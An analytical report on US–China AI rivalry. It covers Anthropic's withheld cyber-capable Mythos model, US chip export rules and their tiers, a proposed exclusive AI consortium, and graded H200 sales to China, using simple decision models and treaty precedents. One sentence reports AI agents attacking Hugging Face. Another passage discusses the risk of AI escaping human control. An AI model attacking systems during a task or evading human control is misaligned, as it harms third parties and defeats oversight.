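Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Instead, the company shared a limited version with about a dozen organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, for defensive work under the name Project Glasswing. No Chinese company took part, and Anthropic reportedly turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

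Anthropic had never officially offered Claude in China, but many Chinese users had used it through workarounds. Few workarounds are possible when a model is available to only a dozen approved customers.

In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards. When it detects a question about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the development of advanced language models, it passes it to a weaker model. This covers attempts at distillation. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles for China's AI labs* (Shen, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan, who thought Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible" to use the new model to speed up their own work.

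Days later, on 12 June, the White House went much further and barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic responded by cutting off every user, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to reverse the order, which they said had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems. The suspension lasted several weeks.

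The order applied equally to Japanese, British and Chinese citizens. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that the State Department was urging other governments to rely on American AI just after Washington had shown that it could withdraw access overnight. The European Union stressed digital sovereignty, and Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin. An Emirati official said it was too early to tell what such decisions would mean.

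The European Commission still signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on 25 June, 13 days after the order. Allies seem to have wanted both a place in the American coalition and some protection against it. A real consortium would face the same difficulty unless its members had a firm right to use what it built.

### What China did, and what people only said

| Response | Documented acts | Reported plans and commentary |
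|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | No clear case caused by Pax Silica or the closed models | Analysts in China expect its security firms to have to develop their own tools |
| Counter-coalition | Beijing proposed, founded and ratified WAICO | An analyst calls it the answer to Pax Silica |
| Retaliation | Beijing restricted exports to two American rare-earth firms in June 2026, over a Pentagon blacklist | Officials are drafting penalties for American AI companies |
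| Requests for access | No public request from the government | A think tank reportedly asked for Mythos Preview, and officials resent the lack of access |
| Willingness to talk | Beijing agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel | The US Treasury secretary expects the two sides to share testing methods |

Chinese companies released strong models soon after the June order. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in mid-July, at the time of the Shanghai conference where Xi celebrated the founding of WAICO. But a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes months to develop, so Moonshot must have started well before Washington acted. The best evidence that an American decision in 2026 changed a company's plans is still Tencent's reaction to the November rule on foreign data centres, and Tencent was reacting to the loss of chips.

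Closed models may slow Chinese developers, who learn a good deal from the American models they can use. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a set of translated Chinese reactions, includes a gloomy article from Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs. Its writer argued that once companies stop selling their best models to the public, developers who are behind will find it harder even to learn how those models solve problems. But Anthropic described in detail what its Mythos model could do, so Chinese laboratories still know that such a model is possible and roughly how valuable it is.

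Analysts in China for the research firm IDC worried more about defence. Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies use much of the same open-source software as everyone else, and companies in Project Glasswing could find and fix its flaws first. This fear is partly exaggerated, because anyone can download the corrected versions. But Chinese users might learn of a flaw later than Glasswing's members, and nobody was using Mythos to check software that only Chinese organisations use.

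Chinese officials reportedly shared the concern. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relays a Bloomberg report from August in which unnamed people said that officials saw Mythos as a possible offensive cyber weapon and resented that Anthropic denied China access even for ordinary purposes. Beijing would probably worry about American use of such a model even if Chinese companies could buy it. But access would at least let them test their own systems against it, so denying it adds somewhat to the worry.

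This is the best available evidence on enmity, or how much Beijing fears an American victory. An official who sees an American model as a weapon has more reason to take risks to catch up than one who sees it as a product. But the evidence is third-hand, and officials who hoped for concessions at the coming summit had a reason to sound alarmed. Their reported plans were also quite restrained. They had drafted options such as sanctions, or adding American AI companies to a list of restricted entities, for use only if Washington moved first. Since Anthropic does no business in China, a penalty on it would have been mostly symbolic.

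China retaliated in 2026 after the United States acted against specific Chinese companies. In June the Pentagon added Alibaba and BYD to a list of firms with alleged military links, and Beijing put export controls on two American rare-earth firms. In July Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, raised the possibility of sanctions on AI developers found to have stolen intellectual property. China's commerce ministry warned that it would take "all necessary measures".

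Beijing was also considering limits on foreign access to some leading Chinese models, according to the Reuters report on the draft letter. Reuters linked the limits to China's own national security agenda, so they are not clearly retaliation. They would undercut the promise of open, shared AI that China uses to recruit members for WAICO.

A think tank's request to one company is weak evidence of what the Chinese government wants, because think tanks in China often have official ties but also have their own research interests. The government held up H200 chips that Chinese companies wanted to buy, which suggests it may not want access to foreign models either. But it may feel differently about a model that could find security flaws in China's power grid, because no domestic industry stands to gain from keeping that model out.

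### Talks while the controls stayed

In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI safety. According to The Korea Times, former Biden administration officials say the Chinese side tied progress to the removal of the chip controls. This is the best example of denial getting in the way of cooperation. Even so, Biden and Xi agreed that November that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

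By 2026 Beijing had dropped the condition, at least in these talks, although most of the chip controls remained in place. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold a dialogue on AI. When Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York in September to discuss AI safety, the Chinese side did not bring up export controls, according to the US trade representative, who attended. At the Washington summit a few days later, the two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet on these results, and China's foreign ministry published a similar account.

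On 16 November Washington announced its rule on foreign data centres, and the next day Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on the 19th. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that AI makes, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. He also said that the United States would go on restricting sales of advanced chips. The Chinese account of the meeting mentioned human control of AI but not the chips.

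Denying a rival technology does not automatically end cooperation. The two governments agreed to talk about AI after years of chip controls, and weeks after Chinese officials reportedly began drafting sanctions. They were still talking days after a new restriction that Chinese companies considered a serious blow.

The reasons Beijing became more willing to talk are less certain. Chan attributes its calm about the export controls to growing confidence in Chinese chips. If so, Chinese officials no longer needed to use safety talks as leverage, and they may also have concluded that Washington would not negotiate away the controls. Fear of Mythos may also have contributed. A government that cannot examine a rival's most dangerous model has a stronger interest in hearing about accidents involving it, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months before the summit. Some of the willingness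 surely had nothing to do with AI, since both leaders wanted to preserve their trade truce.

Their agreement also requires little of either side, since neither has to reveal a model, accept an inspection or slow down. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the scope and operation of the incident channel as still unclear in November. Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release could do more for safety, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on his speech that month. In the speech, he said he expected this exchange but gave no sign that it had begun.

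The United States set at least some of these limits. After the September summit Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. He put the American lead at a year or more, which is longer than most measurements suggest. His reasoning is close to that of the leader in Stafford and Trager's model, who sees no need for a deal once the laggard is far enough behind. The chip controls are meant to produce such a lead, so they may reduce Washington's interest in deeper cooperation more than Beijing's.

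## When would an exclusive consortium lead a rival to join rather than race?

A consortium that pooled its members' chips and AI laboratories would disadvantage an outsider far more than Pax Silica does. Most people who propose one hope the excluded state will eventually stop competing and join. Its choice would depend on the terms of membership, when the offer came and whether it trusted the members to keep their word.

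### What the proposals offer a rival

The best-known plan is the "entente" that Amodei proposed in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A group of democracies would secure their supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. Once ahead, they would use AI to gain military superiority, and they would share AI's benefits with countries that supported them. He compared the sharing to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, he expected the remaining adversaries to find that they too would do better to stop competing.

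In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei spelled out the coalition's terms in June 2026. Members would share chips freely, coordinate their safety rules, spread AI's economic benefits among themselves and defend one another. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. The coalition would start with democracies and later admit other countries that met its standards, ideally the whole world. If some governments never joined, he wanted the coalition to be able to "contain and outcompete" them.

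Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (Lawfare, 2024) puts more weight on how a state manages AI than on how it governs its people. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI and share the benefits of safe systems widely. They would use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undermining either commitment.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats access to chips separately from membership of a joint project. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. He thinks this rule would be easier to enforce than nuclear export controls because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59.

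Belfield also proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies carry out the largest training runs together. They would begin with a pilot project, expand it, absorb the remaining projects, and make agreements with adversaries only in the fifth and last phase. Under these rules, China could qualify for chips long before anyone invited it into the project.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, were more sceptical in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A merger would end the race among Western companies, but they thought it would probably make China race harder. They also worried about giving one project so much power and, on balance, opposed the merger.

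The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop work towards superintelligence, would include China from the start. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led jointly by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and allow groups of more than 16 H100 chips only in monitored buildings. Other countries would join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under threat of sanctions. This plan avoids having to win over a rival later, but both governments would first have to fear the technology more than they fear each other. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist and that the United States would give up its lead.

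### The main objections, and the replies

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, argues that the entente would harm American national security whatever one thinks of China. His main reason is that nobody knows how to control AGI, so a race to build it is a "suicide race" in which it hardly matters who wins. He proposes that each country, for its own protection, ban AI unless its developers can show that it is controllable, and keep developing AI tools that meet that standard.

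In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepts that AI could escape human control but denies that this is inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds alone. He also fears that an autocracy with powerful AI could repress its people permanently. Much of the disagreement depends on how likely the winner is to keep control of its AI. If that chance is 90 per cent, the choice of winner matters in nine races out of ten, but if it is 10 per cent, the choice matters in only one, because the other nine end in the same disaster whoever wins.

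Other critics accuse Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look like aggression to another, and each side's response further alarms the other. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in the magazine Current Affairs, argues that his hostility to China makes an arms race more likely. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, agrees that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

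Some of Amodei's proposals would alarm Beijing even if it understood them correctly. He wants democracies to use AI to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raises, without fully endorsing, the idea that autocracy becomes unacceptable once powerful AI exists. China's leaders could reasonably conclude that the coalition would threaten their hold on power whether or not they cooperated.

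Amodei offers some reassurance, writing that he has no animosity toward China and that each coalition member would keep full authority over its own affairs. In September 2026 he added that democratic governments should also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check whether they comply.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the September essay a "Cold War playbook" and said that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had made the same comparison in June, so the complaint was not only Chinese propaganda. China Daily, another state newspaper, likened the plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as Tom's Hardware's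 *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports. State newspapers would have attacked any plan that included tighter chip controls, but China Daily's complaint does identify something a consortium could offer, which is a say in writing the rules.

A rival that can neither match nor trust a project might try to stop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if states believe AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have a reason to go to war before a rival gets it, especially if that rival cannot credibly promise not to dominate them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They think the threat of sabotage could deter such bids, much as nuclear weapons deter attack.

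Concentrating its work at a few sites would make a consortium easier to guard against spies but also easier to find and attack. Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would survive powerful AI, which might locate submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He offers this as a reason for democracies to build powerful AI first, but it would also give a Chinese planner who agreed with him a reason to act before they did.

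### How the excluded state might decide

An excluded state can compare what it expects from joining with what it expects from building its own industry. A simple version of the comparison needs six quantities:

- **q** is the probability that the members honour their offer.
- **m** is the yearly value of membership, after subtracting the cost of obeying the rules.
- **r** is the yearly value of an independent AI industry.
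- **T** is the number of years until the state can supply itself.
- **C** is what it still has to spend to get there.
- **H** is how many years ahead it looks.

It joins if:

q × m × H > r × (H − T) − C

The formula excludes money the state has already spent, because that money is gone whether the state joins or races. But past investment still matters, because it shortens the time to self-sufficiency and reduces what the state still has to spend.

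Suppose, using invented figures, that membership is worth $60 billion a year to the state. An independent industry is worth more, $100 billion a year, because nobody can cut it off or impose rules on it. The state looks 20 years ahead and puts the chance that the members will keep their promise at 75 per cent. At first it needs ten years and $500 billion to become self-sufficient. Six years later, it needs only four years and $200 billion.

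| | At the start | Six years later |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of an independent industry over the next 20 years | $1,000 billion | $1,600 billion |
| Cost still to pay | $500 billion | $200 billion |
| **Value of racing** | **$500 billion** | **$1,400 billion** |
| **Expected value of joining** | **$900 billion** | **$900 billion** |
| Choice | Join | Race |

At the start, the state joins if it believes there is more than a 42 per cent chance that the members will keep their word. Six years later it refuses to join even if it trusts them completely, because a guaranteed membership would be worth only $1,200 billion. To persuade it to join at the original level of trust, the members would have to make membership worth more than $93 billion a year.

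Denial may push the excluded state into building its own industry. This is a problem for any plan in which the coalition first gains a lead and offers terms afterwards, because by the time of the offer the state would have less need of other countries' industries.

Amodei would answer that powerful AI will arrive before China can supply itself with chips. He puts China several years behind the United States in mass-producing frontier chips, and expects the critical period to fall within those years. Anthropic wants democracies to have a commanding lead by 2028. In the example, suppose the coalition has advanced so far by the sixth year that the excluded state's own industry would be worth only $40 billion a year. Racing is then worth $440 billion, and the state joins after all. The entente therefore depends on AI progressing quickly and on latecomers gaining little. But a state that expects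 this also has the most reason to sabotage the coalition while it still can.

Harsher treatment can make a state less willing to join even as it makes racing less attractive. Suppose that tighter controls at the start cut the value of racing from $500 billion to $400 billion, but also cut the state's trust from 75 to 30 per cent. The expected value of joining falls to $360 billion, which is less than the value of racing, so a state that would have joined now races.

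The formula assumes that a state gets nothing if the members break their promise. If it could keep its own chip factories as a member, it would risk less by joining and could resume the race if the others cheated. The other members would then have less power over it, so they might insist that it stop building. A state might also race in order to join later on better terms. Britain regained access to American nuclear information in 1958, after building its own bombs.

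China fits neither column exactly. It probably won't have the most advanced lithography machines before 2030, which gives it a reason to accept a good offer. But after Washington's reversals over the H20 and Anthropic's models, it has little reason to trust such an offer. Beijing also seems to value independence over better chips, though a share in transformative AI would be a much larger offer.

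The conditions of membership may be a bigger obstacle than the timing. China's government uses AI for surveillance and censorship, and Amodei's terms would require it to give up much of that. Its leaders might consider membership on those terms worse than staying out, in which case no amount of trust would persuade them to join. O'Keefe's and Belfield's conditions mainly concern the safety of frontier AI, so they would require China to give up less.

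Some American policy writers want to prepare for negotiations while extending the US lead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from August 2026, supports a longer lead partly because it would give Washington more leverage in talks. The report behind that list, by the Institute for Progress (IFP), recommends using the US–China dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of checking compliance. In the formula, leverage lowers the value of racing and working checks could raise trust, but both help most if the offer comes before China's need for it declines.

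### What a simulation and past agreements suggest

In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) had language models play 13 actors affected by the American chip controls of October 2022. The models formed 77 coalitions, none of which had members from both the American and Chinese sides. When the researchers told the models to form coalitions across that divide, 37 of 72 did include both sides. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction and do not treat it as a finding about the two countries.

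The result is weak evidence about how governments would behave. The models were presumably trained on a great deal of text about US–China rivalry, and the researchers did not test how the models would respond to a consortium with set terms. In another part of the study, which covered 15 policies, the models approached China more often than any other partner, in 7 of 74 proposals.

Governments have used exclusion to gain members before, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful example. The treaty limited CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members agreed to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later to stop exporting CFCs to them. Every country eventually joined.

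In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett explains why the trade ban worked. An outsider loses more trade as more countries join, so staying out eventually becomes more expensive than joining. Suppose that obeying the treaty costs a country 10, and that losing all foreign trade in these products would cost it 25. It should join once the members account for more than 40 per cent of that trade. The treaty could take effect only after countries that used at least two thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it, so outsiders knew from the start that the group would be large. The threat was also believable, because without a ban CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty.

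The members combined the threat with incentives to join. China and India had still not joined in 1990, when the members created a fund to cover developing countries' costs and promised it an extra $80 million if the two countries joined. Developing countries also had ten more years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The AI consortium would begin with an even larger share of the market, because American companies supply nearly all of the world's AI chips. But China could join the Montreal Protocol whenever it wanted, on the same terms as other developing countries and without changing how it governed. Companies were also developing substitutes for CFCs. The benefit a country could hope for by staying out was cheaper refrigerators, while building its own powerful AI might bring it military security. China can also organise other countries outside the consortium, as it has begun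 to do with its own AI organisation, which would make staying out easier.

William Nordhaus applied similar reasoning to carbon emissions in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would set a minimum price on carbon and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, without a penalty, the only stable groups were ones that cut emissions very little. A small tariff brought most regions in if the carbon price was modest, but a high carbon price was much harder to sustain. An AI consortium that asked China to accept limits on its technology and change its domestic policy would be asking for far more than a modest carbon price.

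Members of Nordhaus's climate club would also find it easier to keep up the penalty than members of an AI consortium, because a tariff brings in revenue while refusing to sell chips loses it. Consortium members would therefore be tempted to make exceptions, as Washington did for the H200 chip. Nordhaus wanted to change trade law so that countries could not retaliate against the tariff, but nobody could stop China from retaliating against an AI consortium by restricting rare earths. His proposal also remains largely untested, because the Climate Club that the G7 launched in 2022 has no such tariff.

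The United States persuaded China to accept limits on missile exports in the 1990s. In 1987 the United States and six allies had agreed on guidelines, the Missile Technology Control Regime, to restrict sales of missiles that could carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. In 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies for selling missile technology to Pakistan, and blocked exports of satellites and fast computers to China. China promised in writing in February 1992 to follow the guidelines, and the United States lifted the sanctions. It imposed new ones in 1993 over further sales to Pakistan, and agreed to lift them after China made a clearer promise in October 1994.

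China had an immediate reason to agree, because it wanted to launch American-made satellites on its own rockets. It also gave up relatively little, since the guidelines limited what it could sell abroad but not the missiles it could build for its own forces. An AI consortium would probably want to limit what China developed at home. China would then be giving up more, and outsiders would find it harder to check whether it complied.

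Later events gave both governments reasons for distrust. In November 2000 China promised not to help other countries build nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and Washington said it would resume licensing satellite launches. Washington stopped issuing the licences again in September 2001, after accusing a Chinese company of selling missile parts to Pakistan. China published formal export rules in 2002 and applied to join the regime in 2004, but the members did not admit it. They doubted its record, so the refusal was not simply a broken promise. Still, a Chinese official considering an AI consortium could point out that China had accepted a Western group's rules before and never become a member.

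## Would tiered access provoke less racing than outright exclusion?

A government can give a rival partial access to AI chips by selling it older chips, limited numbers of better ones, or more each year that it keeps its promises. The United States planned to ration chips to most of the world country by country, and it has repeatedly let China buy weaker chips than the ones it withheld. Only the sales to China directly test how a rival responds to partial access.

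### Three groups of countries

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world and then exempted or rationed countries according to how far Washington trusted them. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive of AI policy documents, creates three groups:

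- **Favoured partners.** Companies from 18 economies could import chips for use within the group without a licence. These were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan.
- **The middle group.** Most other countries each got a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Officials would normally approve licences up to the cap and refuse them after that.
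- **Countries under a US arms embargo.** For China, Russia, Iran and others, officials would presume that the answer was no, however small the order.

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap came to just under 50,000 H100s per country in total over the three years. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, starting with those trained using 10^26 calculations or more. Open-weight models were exempt, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025).

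The rule therefore graded access for every country except its main target, China, which remained almost totally excluded. The caps on other countries were partly meant to leave fewer spare chips that could reach China.

### What Malaysia could have bought

Malaysia, in the middle group, had more to lose than any other member. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by Harithas, cites projections that Malaysia's data centres would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of that suited to Nvidia's best chips. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the national cap of 50,000 would have used 70 megawatts, or 2 per cent of the projected capacity.

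But the cap was only one of several routes:

| Route | Who could use it | Limit in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Each buyer, every year | 1,700 |
| National cap | All licensed buyers together, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| National cap after a deal with Washington | All licensed buyers together, 2025 to 2027 | 100,000 |
| National authorisation | Each approved company, by 2027 | 320,000 |
| Universal authorisation | Each approved company from the United States or a favoured partner | 7 per cent of the company's chips |

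Small orders and chips for approved companies did not count towards the cap. One approved Malaysian company could therefore have installed more than six times as many chips as the national cap allowed, and an American cloud company with a million H100s could have brought in another 70,000. The rule restricted who could own chips in Malaysia, and on what terms, more tightly than it restricted how many could be installed there.

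The terms were demanding. An approved company had to stop relying on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, report its chips to Washington twice a year and accept inspections of its records. Without special permission, it could not train the most advanced closed models for customers from Malaysia or any other country outside the favoured group. It could still rent those customers chips to run finished models. CSIS expected many data centre owners to avoid the wait for approval by leasing their buildings to American companies.

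The cap would also have shrunk relative to the frontier. National Law Review (2026) puts the TPP of Nvidia's newer B200 at 36,000, so the cap of 790 million TPP would cover about 22,000 of them. That equals the computing power of 50,000 H100s, but a country held to a fixed amount falls behind as others buy more. CSIS thinks this was deliberate and that the middle group was meant to stay at least a generation behind.

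### Would capped countries have turned to China?

The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the rule would let countries share in the benefits of AI if they accepted precautions against theft and misuse. Jake Sullivan said it would also keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries. The rule gave countries a reason to cooperate, since a government that gave Washington suitable assurances could double its cap.

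Nvidia and AMD warned that the limits could push countries towards Chinese suppliers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft president Brad Smith told the Senate that the rule had sent 120 nations a message that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI. All three companies wanted to sell more abroad, but the European Commission also objected because several EU members were in the middle group.

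Harithas doubted that Huawei could replace Nvidia abroad in the short term, because its chips were worse and China needed them at home. Huawei's output in 2026 supports his view. He was more worried that middle-group countries would jointly develop modest chips of their own, or build on Chinese open-weight models, which American quotas don't limit. He compared their position with China's in 2019, when American sanctions convinced Beijing that it could not rely on foreign suppliers. The comparison is weak, because a country with 50,000 H100s and the right to buy more under supervision has much less reason to build a chip industry than one that has lost its supplier. But his concern about open models was well founded, because switching to a free model costs far less than switching to a different chip.

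Countries also judged their tier against the access they had before. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed licences since 2023, so the rule offered them a clearer path to approval, although they disliked the caps. Poland and India were put in the same middle tier, but this was a demotion for them because they had been able to buy freely. Lai and Hawkins list Poland and India among the dozens of countries that the rule controlled for the first time, in *Trump to rescind global chip curbs, prep new AI restrictions*.

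Nobody knows how the middle group would have behaved under the caps, because the Trump administration said in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. It called the rule too complex and planned to negotiate access with individual governments instead. Within hours, Nvidia and AMD announced large deals with Saudi Arabia, according to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*.

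Washington also tried to keep buyers from turning to Chinese chips instead. Capacity Media reports that the US government planned to warn companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would break American export law. China's commerce ministry replied that companies enforcing such a restriction might break Chinese law. Low purchases of Huawei chips after that don't necessarily show that a country was content with its American supply.

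### From quotas to licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. The document that limited Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres also introduced licence requirements for all advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chips going to about 40 countries already needed such licences, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that Washington chose the five countries because it saw an unacceptable risk that chips sent there would end up in China, and that it can add more countries later.

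The United States therefore repealed its tiers but kept a version of them. Companies with American headquarters don't need a licence in the five countries if the exporter files monthly reports. For everyone else there, officials decide case by case, considering the country's own export controls and its cooperation with Washington, as Katten notes. Malaysia no longer faces a cap, but it has lost the presumption of approval that came with it. With case-by-case licences instead of a quota, a data centre owner can't know how many chips the country will get, or whether it will get any.

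Investors disliked the uncertainty. Shares in two Malaysian data centre suppliers fell by nearly 20 per cent the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown*. An adviser to AI companies told CNA, in *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, that lenders will not finance a project without knowing when the chips will arrive.

The two governments that responded most visibly moved closer to Washington, not Beijing. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia, Both Pledge Compliance* reports that Singapore's prime minister offered to help American officials check how companies there use their chips, and that Malaysia's trade minister told data centre operators to comply. Both statements came within two days of the announcement, so they are weak evidence of what either country will do over several years.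 Companies may find it harder to keep both sides happy. Okun and Viterale's *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* quotes Greg Poling of CSIS, who sums up Washington's message to buyers of its best chips as "you can't have Chinese customers, period".

### Weaker chips for China

China has had tiered access since 2022, mostly because Nvidia designed chips to fit what the rules allowed. The US deliberately offered to allow sales of the H200, an older but much stronger chip.

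| Chip | Approximate TPP | Status for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | Legal until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | Legal until April 2025, then blocked, then allowed again from July |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | Licences case by case since January 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 10,800 | Made for the Chinese market |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | Washington normally refuses |

The 910C figure comes from the Institute for Progress's assumption that five 910Cs equal one Nvidia B300, which has a TPP of about 54,000. The H800 matched the H100 except for slower connections.

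In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the dependence argument bluntly. Defending renewed H20 sales, he told CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Chinese regulators soon summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had security flaws and discouraged companies from buying it. The Financial Times reported that officials had found Lutnick's remarks insulting. The remarks may only have given them an occasion to do what they already wanted, since the H20 was a weak chip and easy to give up.

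The H200 was a better test because it was a much more powerful chip. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of about that performance. Sellers had to show that the exports would not cause shortages for American customers, limit their sales to China to at most half of their US sales, and have an independent laboratory test the chips. Buyers had to have procedures for screening their own customers.

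Beijing largely turned the offer down. Reuters reported that month that customs agents had orders not to let H200s in, and in April Lutnick said the sales had still brought in no revenue. By November, about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. The American path for selling them was still open late that month, according to Katten.

### Can partial sales keep a rival dependent?

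Partial sales, along with smuggled and rented chips, kept Chinese AI developers dependent on Nvidia for a time. But the sales did not persuade Beijing to stop funding a domestic chip industry. When Beijing decided that the industry needed customers, it could overrule the developers who still wanted Nvidia's chips.

The H200 offer also came late. Washington had blocked the H20 and then allowed it again within three months, so a company that planned around the H200 might lose access to it too. An offer made after years of denial is worth less than the same offer made earlier, because the buyer has more reason to doubt it and a larger domestic industry to protect.

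Sellers also have limited room to choose the grade, because a weak chip loses out to domestic ones and a strong one helps the rival's laboratories. By the figures in the table, the H20 had less than a quarter of a 910C's computing power and sold mainly because of its memory and Nvidia's software. The H200 has about one and a half times as much as a 910C. Huawei expects its Ascend 970 to come close to the B200 in late 2028, so a graded offer would have to rise to about that level to remain attractive. Washington would then be returning to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022. For now, the shortage of Huawei chips gives sellers more room than a comparison of computing power suggests, because a customer facing a year's wait for a 910C may gladly buy an H200.

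Whether graded sales would make a race safer depends on what they do to Beijing's fears. In Armstrong's model, the most safety a leader can afford is the capability gap divided by the follower's enmity. Suppose that full exclusion produces a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.9, as in the earlier example, and that selling some chips narrows the gap to 0.35:

| Policy | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety level |
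|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| Partial sales that Beijing trusts | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Partial sales that Beijing does not trust | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.39 |

Partial sales help if they reassure the rival. If they don't, the leader gives up part of its lead without slowing the race. American chip sales to China since 2025 look more like the second case, because Washington has changed the terms several times and the US commerce secretary said the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

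### How much computing power was at stake?

Opponents of the H200 sales thought the sales would help China's AI laboratories far more than they would help American influence. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, American companies would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power from chips made in 2026 as Chinese companies would. With unrestricted H200 sales, the advantage would shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and how the chips were used.

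Even the smallest of these changes, from 21 times to 6.7 times, is a factor of about three. At the rate used earlier, 3.25 months of progress per doubling, that equals about five months. This probably overstates what sales would have added, because Chinese companies were also smuggling and renting chips, and the estimate covers only one year's production. The January rule also limited sales.

The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, a more modest example, would have added 21 per cent to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's count of China's computing power, or about 0.3 of a doubling. Spread evenly among Chinese developers, they would have been worth about a month. A single laboratory that received most of them would have gained much more.

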